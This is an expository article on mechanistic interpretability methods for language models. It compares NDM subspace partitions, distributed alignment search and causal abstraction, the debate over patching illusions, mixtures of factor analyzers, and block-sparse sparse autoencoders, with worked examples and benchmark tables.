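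Subspace 6 had the second-largest effect on remembered answers, and it seems to hold knowledge about the last person the model recognized. When a new sentence began with "Kenneth", which did not yet identify anyone, the subspace still held "Literature" from the previous laureate. It held similar content at words such as "Nobel" and "Prize". Huang and Hahn propose, but have not tested, that MLP layers retrieve a fact into a block like subspace 2, and that attention heads then copy it to other positions, into a block like subspace 6 in a later layer. The prompts they read also contained only true statements, so "Literature" could have come from either the text or memory.

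The separation may exist only in the middle layers, which the researchers examined because of preliminary patching results. In early layers, a subspace for the current token could affect both routes, because both begin with the name. In late layers, the model may already have selected one of the two answers and stored the result in a single subspace.

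## What it takes for a subspace to count as a variable

Patching certain subspaces changed the answer in GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma, but damaging any important part of a network can do that. If a subspace holds a variable, changing the variable's value should change the output in the way the new value implies. In the prompt about a war that began in 1732, replacing "32" with "50" should leave 51 to 99 as likely endings and make 33 to 50 unlikely. A patch that only disrupted the model would lower the probability of both ranges.

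### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system such as a neural network. The algorithm consists of variables and rules for calculating each one from earlier ones. To compare it with a network, a researcher assigns each variable to a part of the network. The description is correct if changing a part always has the same effect on the network's output as changing its variable has on the algorithm's output. A part that passes this test is a model variable, relative to that algorithm and the inputs tested.

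The test uses patching, here called an interchange intervention. The clean input is called the base and the corrupted input is called the source. The researcher makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both.

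A small example comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A network decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both statements are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network never makes a mistake.

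Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. In the base input only q is true, and in the source input both are. If the algorithm takes p from the source, both statements are true and it answers "true". If the network takes h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94, the sum is 1.54 and it answers "false", so the guess is wrong. But h₁ and h₂ are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives one coordinate equal to p and another equal to q, and every swap then has the right effect.

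The wrong guess still scores 94%, because only the pair above fails out of the 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the right answer after the swap is "true" for only four pairs. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a baseline.

### Learning the subspace from a hypothesis

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations automatically:

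1. Write down an algorithm for the task, and choose the variables to look for.
2. Choose a layer and token position, and the number of dimensions for each variable.
3. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to calculate the correct output after each swap.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network with the current rotation, and measure how far its output is from the correct one.
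5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. The natural algorithm compares each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two comparisons with an accuracy of 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. By the third layer, the accuracy was near 50%, about what guessing would give, presumably because the network had already combined the two results. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50% in every layer. (These are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.)

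A subspace can score perfectly without encoding the intended variable. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, again with 100% accuracy. But a further search found a smaller part of that subspace that encoded the identity of one of the words, with 97 to 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore held the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words at once also swaps their relation, so the original test gives the same result in either case. In the network that compared objects, the same check scored only about 51%, which suggests that this network did store the comparison. An NDM block of 32 dimensions or more could likewise contain several smaller variables.

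DAS has two kinds of information that NDM lacks. The algorithm provides the correct output for each swap, and the error signal passes through the later layers, so the search favours directions that those layers use. NDM uses only activations from one place in the model. *activation space interpretability may be doomed* objects more generally that we can't tell whether the features found are the ones a model uses without looking at what it does with its activations.

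Supervised methods need a separate search for each variable, with its own pairs of inputs. The researcher also has to choose the size of the subspace, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size. A later formulation in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reserves a subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. NDM doesn't set aside a subspace for such activity, so it might account for some of the blocks that nobody could interpret.

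Supervision seems to help when a hypothesis is available. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), which compares methods on shared tasks, DAS was the best at locating causal variables, while SAE features did no better than the network's ordinary dimensions. The comparison favours DAS in one respect, because DAS trains on the variable it has to find. NDM has no score because the benchmark predates it.

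### The case for NDM's subspaces

Huang and Hahn describe their subspaces as similar to variables that the model uses. Their case depends on four claims:

| Claim | Existing evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace has most of the effect | Patching tests in GPT-2, with a clearly dominant block in three of five | Tests on circuits that played no part in choosing the settings |
| The same subspace serves every value | Average effects over prompts with random names or years | Separate results for each value |
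| It always holds the same kind of information | Preimages, which the developers interpreted | Blind scoring by other people |
| Later components read it | Patches change the output | Which components respond, and whether they do so in normal operation |

The averages offer some support for the claim about values. If half the names were in one block and half in another, the average effect would be split between them. In the test of the previous token, a single block has nearly the whole effect, which suggests that most names share that block. But a few exceptions would barely change the average.

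The test of the starting year is narrower. It covers many original years but always replaces them with "01", so it shows what happens when the patch removes a year's lower limit, not whether the block can pass on an arbitrary new year. Replacing "32" with "50" would test that. The existing measure, the fall in the probability of years above the original year, cannot distinguish a successful swap from a loss of information.

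None of the five tests measures interchange intervention accuracy, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* provides a useful comparison for one of them, NDM's third test. In it, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used DAS to find a single direction for the subject's position in GPT-2 Small. They made the same kind of swap as in NDM's test, in the same place, at the last token after layer 8. Patching that direction removed 141% of the difference between the scores for the two names, so on average it reversed the preference, and the model gave the other name in 75% of cases. Patching the whole activation removed 124% and changed the answer in 55% of cases.

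NDM's best block in that test lowered the difference by 2.31. The average difference was about 3.5 in the prompts that Makelov and colleagues used, so patching the block removed roughly two-thirds of it. On average, this weakened the model's preference for the right name without reversing it. The prompts were not identical, and DAS had trained for exactly this effect, but the comparison suggests that NDM's 32-dimensional block captured only part of a variable that a single direction can control.

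### How a patch can mislead

A subspace can have a strong effect when patched even if it plays no role in normal operation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first varies between inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant.

The clean activation is (−1, 0) and the corrupted one is (1, 0). Replacing the whole activation has no effect, because the second coordinate is 0 in both. Now suppose we patch only along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its projection onto this direction is (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output.

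The tilted direction takes its variation from the first coordinate and its effect from the second, so it looks like a variable even though the network passes no information through either coordinate. Patching along the other tilted direction, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), which moves the second coordinate the opposite way, so the changes to that coordinate cancel when we patch both directions. It is therefore a warning sign when patching a subspace has a strong effect but patching the whole activation has little.

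Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the MLP neurons of layer 8 in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work on the circuit for names had found no significant contribution from that layer. Patching all of these neurons strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8%, but patching a single direction that DAS found in their activations reduced the preference by 47%.

To find where the effect came from, they split this direction into two parts. The layer's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Patching only the part of the direction in those dimensions had no effect, as expected. Patching only the other part removed 13.5% of the preference. Most of the original effect therefore needed both parts together, as in the example with two coordinates.

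### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such effects are facts about how networks distribute information. Activations normally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine representation can lie partly along those directions.

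Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal, but patching the tilted direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes the output as if x had changed. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Wu and colleagues apply the splitting test to the third coordinate, direction (0, 0, 1). The part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this part in the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the one coordinate that everyone accepts as genuine.

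This calculation depends on the length of the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the apparent illusion larger, but patching along the rescaled direction changes h to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives an output of 5, so the whole effect remains. The splitting test still fails, because the tilted direction also keeps its whole effect after the same correction. With only one output, every direction that affects it leaves the same remaining part, so the test cannot separate genuine directions from misleading ones in this network.

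Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating its middle layer swaps the roles of the tilted direction and the third coordinate. They consider GPT-2 different because a similar rotation there would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream in Wu and colleagues' replication. They regard the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a percentage of the score difference can exaggerate tiny changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the difference disappears, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same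 task. Three components that each shift the difference by half would together change the answer, although none would do so alone.

Whether normal inputs produce the effect matters more than the label in deciding whether a subspace is a variable. In the example with two coordinates, no input produces (0, 1). The network's response to that point is a real property of the network, but it does not show that the network uses the tilted direction to process ordinary text, so by this standard the direction is not a model variable, regardless of its score.

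### Low mutual information as a safeguard

Huang and Hahn argue that NDM would not choose a misleading split like this one. Suppose the first coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the second is always 0. The activation's coordinates along the two tilted directions are always equal, so they have 1 bit of mutual information. Its coordinates along the original axes have none, because the second never varies. NDM looks for subspaces with little mutual information, so it should choose the original axes, and patching either of those correctly has no effect.

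They add that their experiments patch the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely, and that they checked the subspaces by reading preimages. The argument is good, but it is strongest for exact independence, which NDM does not achieve. In GPT-2, NDM merges two 32-dimensional blocks only if they share more than about 3.7 bits. Whether the subject comes first or second carries at most 1 bit, so two blocks could each contain a copy without being merged. The rotation might still remove this dependence, but it minimizes distances over ordinary text, where such a small variable has little influence.

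Huang and Hahn also say that values from different subspaces can combine "more or less freely" without creating unusual activations, but their own interpretations suggest exceptions. After layer 4, five blocks encode the most recent tokens. Patching one of them can produce an activation in which one block indicates "a" and another indicates "the", which may never happen in normal operation. Later layers might respond to the mismatch rather than to the new value.

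Researchers could look for such cases by also checking whether patched activations stay close to ones that real inputs produce, or by comparing each block's effect with that of the whole activation. In the experiment on facts in Qwen, when the corrupted prompt removed the remembered fact, replacing the whole activation had the same effect as replacing subspace 2, so the effect is unlikely to have come from two subspaces that normally cancel out.

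### What happens when the map is too flexible

The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to variables, including highly nonlinear maps as well as rotations. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the test nearly meaningless, because flexible enough maps can match almost any algorithm to a network.

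Suppose every input produces a different activation. We can write a table that gives each activation two labels, one for the value of an imagined variable and one unique to the input. Swapping in a value from another input can then create a pair of labels that no input has. We can assign this new pair to any activation, so we choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. If the network can produce every necessary answer, it can match the algorithm perfectly, but only because we built the algorithm into the table.

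Rotations are far less flexible, but they do not remove the problem entirely. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on an object-comparison task. DAS did no better than chance in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because DAS had more random structure to search. They conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but the result also shows why a high score in a large network needs a control.

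Testing on new examples is another safeguard. Wu and colleagues criticize an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction that always makes the model give the second answer would succeed on its pair without representing anything general about location.

NDM is less prone to this kind of overfitting because it fixes the rotation before any patching, so the rotation cannot adapt to the desired answers. Huang and Hahn did use the patching tests to choose the settings, but this leaves far less room for overfitting than training the rotation on the answers. Random rotations of the same space also score much lower, so having a dozen or so blocks to choose from cannot explain the concentrated effects.

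Even when the rotation is fixed, a researcher can misinterpret the subspace. DAS starts with a hypothesis and looks for a subspace that matches it, whereas with NDM the researcher decides what a subspace represents after finding it. For example, the block that carries the starting year seems to hold induction output in general. A stricter test would be to state an algorithm in advance, keep the block fixed, and measure interchange intervention accuracy on new prompts. Because the rotation would not be trained further, a high score would be stronger evidence than the same score from DAS.

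### Tracing circuits through the weights

Huang and Hahn propose examining the network's weights to show that later components read a subspace. An attention head uses separate matrices to compute queries, keys and values from the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions receive attention, and the values determine what information the head copies. A fourth matrix writes the result back to the stream. One could connect subspaces across layers into a circuit by checking which subspaces these matrices read from and write to. This circuit would be the same for every input, unlike a circuit of SAE features.

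One simple measure uses the projection P_s onto subspace s. If W is a matrix that reads from the stream, the share of its weight in that subspace is

‖WP_s‖² / ‖W‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The subspaces are orthogonal and fill the whole space, so their shares add up to 1. A matrix with no preference would have an average share of d_s/d. For the 64-dimensional block that holds the previous token after layer 4 of GPT-2, this is 64/768, or about 8%. If the block holds the variable that induction heads use, the key matrices of those heads in layer 5 should have a much larger share there.

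Attention scores allow a more specific prediction. Each score depends on one activation through the query and another through the key, so 11 subspaces give 121 pairs. For an induction head, a large part of the score should come from pairing the current-token subspace in the query with the previous-token subspace in the key.

The weights alone cannot show whether a subspace counts as a variable, because a matrix may have large weights for a subspace whose activations hardly vary, or small weights for one whose activations vary a lot. Each layer also has its own partition into subspaces, so tracing a circuit also requires matching the subspaces of one layer with those of the next. MLP layers are even harder to analyze because their output depends nonlinearly on their entire input.

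Huang and Hahn leave subspace circuits to future work. Other researchers have traced individual channels, such as the three-dimensional one in GPT-2 from *Talking Heads*. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the key to the cabinet". They found that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main route, and that the information passes through a single dimension of that head. They identified this route by intervening on activations in a task they had chosen, without first dividing up the whole space.

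Studies of single heads also suggest why subspaces could be useful units. Wu and colleagues found that no single head in layer 8 of GPT-2 was enough to change the subject's position. The two most important heads together had an accuracy below 20%, while one direction in the residual stream after that layer reached about 70%. In Pythia-1B, two heads controlled the choice of verb early in training and a different head did later, though the model's accuracy stayed fairly stable. A diagram of heads would show these as separate routes, even if they pass on the same variable.

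The method that Yao and colleagues used to trace neurons could also test NDM's blocks. They changed a neuron's activation and measured the effect, then repeated the change while holding the information that a particular head carried at its original value. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. For NDM, one could patch the previous-token block after layer 4 while keeping the keys of the induction heads fixed. If the effect disappeared, those heads would be what reads the block.

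## Alternatives to a single orthogonal partition

A partition is the same for every token of every text, and the dimensions of its orthogonal subspaces must add up to the dimension of the whole space. This is wasteful for variables that exist only in some contexts. For example, a model reading program code may track how deeply the brackets are nested, but a recipe has no nesting depth to track. The partition still reserves dimensions for nesting depth when the model reads a recipe, even though the model could use them to represent something else.

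A model trained on general web text may also track more variables than a partition has room for, though only a few at a time. NDM's starting blocks are larger than necessary for variables with very few values. Huang and Hahn think models very likely use such variables.

Two families of methods published in 2026 relax these assumptions. One gives each region of activation space its own small set of directions. The other learns thousands of small subspaces, which may overlap, and uses only a few of them for each activation.

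### Regions with their own directions

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, describes activation space as a collection of regions. Each region k has a centre μ_k and a few directions along which its activations vary, which form the columns of a matrix W_k. An activation in the region has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where z gives the distance to move along each direction and ε is independent noise in every coordinate. Both follow bell curves, so each region is a stretched cloud of points.

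Suppose a plane contains two equally common regions, both with a noise variance of 1. The first has its centre at (10, 0) and W = (0, 2), so it varies mainly vertically. The second has its centre at (0, 10) and W = (2, 0), so it varies mainly horizontally. The activation (9, 3) is one unit to the left of the first centre and three units above it. The first region has a horizontal variance of 1 and a vertical variance of 2² + 1 = 5. Dividing each squared difference by its variance gives a squared distance of 1/1 + 9/5 = 2.8. For the second region, the squared distance is 81/5 + 49/1 = 65.2, so the model assigns the activation to the first region with near certainty. It attributes 2.4 of the three vertical units to the region's direction and the rest to noise. The activation is then the sum of the centre (10, 0), a local offset (0, 2.4) and a remainder (−1, 0.6).

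*From Directions to Regions* fitted such models, without labels, to activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten directions in each. Clustering 4 million activations gave the starting centres. Gradient descent then adjusted the centres, directions, noise and region frequencies to maximise the probability of 100 million activations from ordinary text.

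One region in Llama centred on the token "National", and its directions separated sports leagues from committees and from registers of historic places. Another covered genres of film and fiction. Regions in Gemma mostly corresponded to tokens, while those in Llama mostly corresponded to themes. Broad concepts such as emotions extended over several regions. When the researchers had a language model compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Someone looking for a single variable would still have to decide which regions belong together.

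### How well regions locate known variables

The researchers tested MFA on two tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The first concerns attributes of places, and the second concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In both, a supervised procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) selected the MFA components to swap between inputs, so the scores do depend on labels even though the MFA does not. These are the accuracies in percent:

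| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM alone | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
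| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama: answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task and narrowly beat DAS on continents. For the answer position, it trailed DAS by 12 points in Gemma and 21 in Llama, where even PCA did better. The comparison with SAEs may overstate MFA's advantage, because the researchers fitted MFA to the benchmark's own training examples.

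In Gemma, they also restricted the mask to the centres. The scores for places hardly changed, but accuracy on the answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Gemma thus encodes a place's continent mostly by which region the activation falls in, whereas the answer position varies within regions.

A second experiment steered the models by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre, x → (1 − α)x + αμ, and letting the model continue the words "I think that". A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the region's theme. The median score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, except at one layer. Simple prompting and a supervised method did better. Steering of this kind is weak evidence that a region isolates a variable, because moving towards the centre progressively removes whatever else the activation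 contained, until nothing of the original remains at α = 1.

### Mixtures and sums

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) assumes that each activation comes from a single region. When several regions could have produced the activation, it averages their contributions, with weights that add up to 1. But an activation usually contains several kinds of information. Suppose one variable contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 4), so that the activation is (3, 4). If one region can supply only (3, 0) and another only (0, 4), every weighted average of the two lies on the line between those points, which doesn't pass through (3, 4).

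A region could instead cover one combination of values. With 100 previous tokens and 100 topics, that might take 10,000 regions, whereas a partition could use two subspaces. Fewer regions are needed if each one covers a topic and represents the previous token with directions inside the region. However, the model doesn't require different regions to use the same directions for the previous token.

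### Why a sparse autoencoder splits a feature

An SAE avoids this problem because it describes an activation as a sum, but it gives each dictionary entry only one direction. If a feature needs several dimensions, an SAE tends to spread it over many entries, which researchers call feature splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) selects 77 entries from a published SAE for Mistral 7B based on their response to month names. The 12 most important make up only 28% of the 77 entries' total activation on those names.

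Splitting has a geometric cause. Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one direction at a time. If a point is 5.7° from the nearest direction, its reconstruction error is sin 5.7° ≈ 0.1. To keep the error below 10%, each direction can cover only 11.5° of arc and the matching arc on the opposite side, so the whole circle takes 16 directions. Halving the error to 5% takes 32 directions. Two perpendicular directions would represent every point exactly, but only if both could be active together.

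Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature has d dimensions and length t, and at most k < d directions may be active for it, then keeping the error below a small ε requires at least

C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. With 16 dimensions and four active directions, halving the error multiplies this bound by eight. The proof requires the feature's values to fill a continuous patch of its subspace. Seven separate weekdays would not, since seven directions could represent them without error.

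The second cause is that the standard SAE objective penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the active entries. Representing (0.71, 0.71) with the two axes gives a penalty of 1.42, but using a third direction that points straight at it gives a penalty of only 1. The third direction therefore lowers the loss without expanding what the dictionary can represent. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any extra direction in the feature's subspace does the same if the values are uniform on a sphere, the penalty isn't too strong, and the SAE finds the best code for each input. The result doesn't apply to SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

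An experiment with synthetic data shows how a tight limit on active entries affects that second kind of SAE. Each activation was the sum of four features, with up to 16 dimensions each. With 64 active entries per activation, about 32 entries accounted for most of the representation of a 16-dimensional feature. With 32 active entries, an average of eight per feature, that number rose to about 647. The SAE also explained 47% of the variance in those features, down from 93%, so the larger number reflects both splitting and a failure to represent the features.

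### Switching whole blocks on and off

A block-sparse dictionary replaces each direction with a small subspace, or block, and limits the number of active blocks. Within an active block, all the coordinates may vary freely. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such a model a block-sparse featurizer. It reconstructs an activation as

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g,

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g contains its coordinates, which are zero for most blocks. A gate keeps the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and training minimizes the squared reconstruction error. The gate depends only on lengths, so rotating the directions inside a block makes no difference, as with a partition.

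Suppose block A spans the first two axes of a three-dimensional space and block B spans the last two. The projection of the activation (3, 4, 1) has length 5 in A and √17 ≈ 4.1 in B. If k is 1, the gate selects A, which returns (3, 4, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, 0, 1). If k is 2 and each block returns its projection, the sum is (3, 8, 1), which includes the 4 twice because both blocks contain the second axis. Blocks that are often active together therefore work best when they are nearly perpendicular, while blocks that are rarely active together can share dimensions with little double counting. In Huang and Hahn's toy networks, groups that were rarely active together also overlapped more.

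Fel and colleagues implemented the idea in three ways:

- The vanilla version learns separate matrices for computing the coordinates and for reconstructing the activation.
- The Grassmannian version uses the same matrix for both, apart from a learned scale, and makes the directions within each block perpendicular.
- The group lasso version subtracts a constant from every block's length, drops the blocks that reach zero, and adds a penalty on the sum of the lengths.

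They also derive the objective from a probabilistic model. They assume that the dictionary is known, the noise is Gaussian, each block is active independently with the same probability, and the values of an active block are uniformly distributed within a ball. The most probable explanation of an activation then minimizes half the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. This justifies penalizing the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions, but it does not show that training will find the right blocks.

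To test this, they added up known shapes, such as circles and spheres, in random orientations and compared what each method recovered. The block-sparse versions explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE and 38% for an MFA. When they added the MFA's subspaces together instead of averaging them, its score rose to 88%, so the MFA had learned much of the right geometry but combined it wrongly. Because the test data were sums by design, the result confirms that mixtures handle sums poorly, but it doesn't show that real activations are sums.

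### Evidence from image models

Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by the total number of bits needed to describe an activation. Grouping directions into blocks reduces the bits needed to specify which parts of the dictionary are active. Choosing ten three-dimensional blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas choosing 30 individual directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

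InceptionV1, an older image classifier, contains neurons that each respond to curves of a certain orientation. SAE features divide the orientations the same way, but more finely. Fel and colleagues found a single block that responds to every orientation and represents the angle by position within the block. They also rendered 12 objects under a moving artificial sun and found one block in DINOv3 whose length followed the brightness of the light, whatever the object. This block comes close to being a variable in the statistical sense, although they did not intervene on it in that experiment.

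Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would need changes to suit language, but Dalili and Mahdavi applied almost the same idea to language models in work published the same month.

### Subspace-aware autoencoders for language

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE uses the same kind of gate but adds a penalty on the size of each block:

average ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k ‖D_k E_k‖_*.

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and E_k and D_k are the matrices that write into and read out of block k. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it uses each direction. The penalty should shrink unneeded directions, so that a block with room for ten dimensions can represent a feature with one. It only partly did so in a synthetic test, where blocks that matched one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions on average without the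 penalty and 4.2 with it.

They prove that, at the lowest possible loss, a single block represents the feature and spans exactly its subspace. Intuitively, any sizeable part of a sphere extends in all of the sphere's dimensions, so two blocks that shared the feature would both need every dimension, and the objective would penalize those dimensions twice. The proof assumes that no other feature is present, that the feature's values are uniform on a sphere without noise, that one block is active at a time and is large enough, and that λ is positive but below t²/d. It also concerns the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

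For activations with several features, they cite an older guarantee for a different algorithm that already knows the dictionary. It holds if the number of active features s is below ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest dot product between unit vectors from different features. Their main GPT-2 model has 20 active blocks, so μ would have to be below 1/39 ≈ 0.026. By the Welch bound, at most about 1,550 directions in 768 dimensions can be that close to perpendicular, so a dictionary of 4,096 blocks can't satisfy the condition, whatever their size. Recovery may still work because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

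In that model, each block has six dimensions, so 120 of the dictionary's 24,576 coordinates are active at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi compared it with three ordinary SAEs with the same dictionary size, training data and target number of active coordinates:

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality retained with reconstructed activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
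| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when the entries that normally represent a feature are weak or inactive and other entries represent it instead. Identifying a member means, for example, determining which weekday a text mentions from one block or from up to six SAE entries. With a budget of 24 coordinates, blocks scored 94.8% and the ordinary SAE scored 86.7%, so the SAE also had much of the information but spread it over more entries. The family absorption test gives blocks an advantage because it treats a whole block as one unit but each SAE entry separately. On first letters, blocks had the lowest average absorption in only some settings.

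Interventions in Mistral 7B give stronger evidence that the model uses these subspaces. In prompts that call for a month, removing the activation's component in one block's subspace reduced the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised this probability from 6% to 79%, while control vectors never raised it above 8%. Weekdays gave similar results. Since month names still had 41% of the probability after the removal, other parts of the activation probably also helped predict a month.

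A block does not always match one variable. A single block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own part of the block. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not provide meaningful coordinates inside it.

### Splitting between blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian version on synthetic data in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They placed 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, in a 128-dimensional space and added up four at a time. The best-matching block explained 77% of the variance in a feature's contribution on average, compared with 36% for a single SAE entry. Grouping the SAE's entries after training raised its score to as much as 65%. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE reached only 59%, while the block-sparse model was unaffected.

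The results were fairly consistent across ten training runs, although some curved features fitted into one block in some runs and split across two in others. When a feature split, the two blocks usually held perpendicular parts of it. Both blocks started to learn the feature at about the same time and then diverged. Jerpelea and Ananthram could not fully explain why.

Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and allowing more blocks to be active made it worse. With eight active blocks instead of the correct four, every feature split. Nobody knows the correct number of active blocks for a real model, and it probably differs between inputs.

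A new gate called Tournament Top-K reduced the problem. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If two blocks later become very similar, the one that has won more often excludes the other from then on whenever they compete. On correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. The rule restores something close to NDM's requirement that subspaces be perpendicular, but only among blocks active for the same input.

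A three-dimensional block also sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. Mixing block sizes should have helped, but all four training schemes failed because features settled early into blocks of the wrong size and could not move. In brief tests on the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were also split across blocks, so Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove several blocks at once to see a causal effect.

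### One variable under three methods

The previous token is a demanding example for all these methods because it is almost always present and has thousands of possible values. NDM found a 64-dimensional block for it after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. Nobody has run the same test on the other two families, so their entries in the table are predictions from how the methods work:

| | Partition (NDM) | Regions (MFA) | Block-sparse dictionary |
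|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the previous token | One block | Local directions within many regions, or separate regions | Many small blocks, perhaps one for each family of tokens |
| Same unit for every input | Yes | No, it depends on the region | Blocks are fixed, but different ones are active |
| Whole activation accounted for | Yes, exactly | No, the model treats the rest as noise | No, some reconstruction error remains |
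| Chosen by hand | Starting block size, merging threshold and schedule, size of neighbour search | Number of regions, directions per region | Number and size of blocks, number active or strength of penalty |

If information about the previous token really fills 64 dimensions, representing it in full would take at least 11 six-dimensional blocks, more than half of the 20 that Dalili and Mahdavi's model may use. The dictionary would probably use fewer blocks by having separate ones for different families of tokens. Replacing "under" with "May" would then require switching one block off and another on, which is the same difficulty as with single SAE entries.

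A block-sparse dictionary looks more suitable for the nesting depth of brackets. A small block could represent the depth in program code and be inactive in a recipe, whereas NDM would have to reserve dimensions for it on every input. An MFA could also add directions for it only in the regions that contain code.

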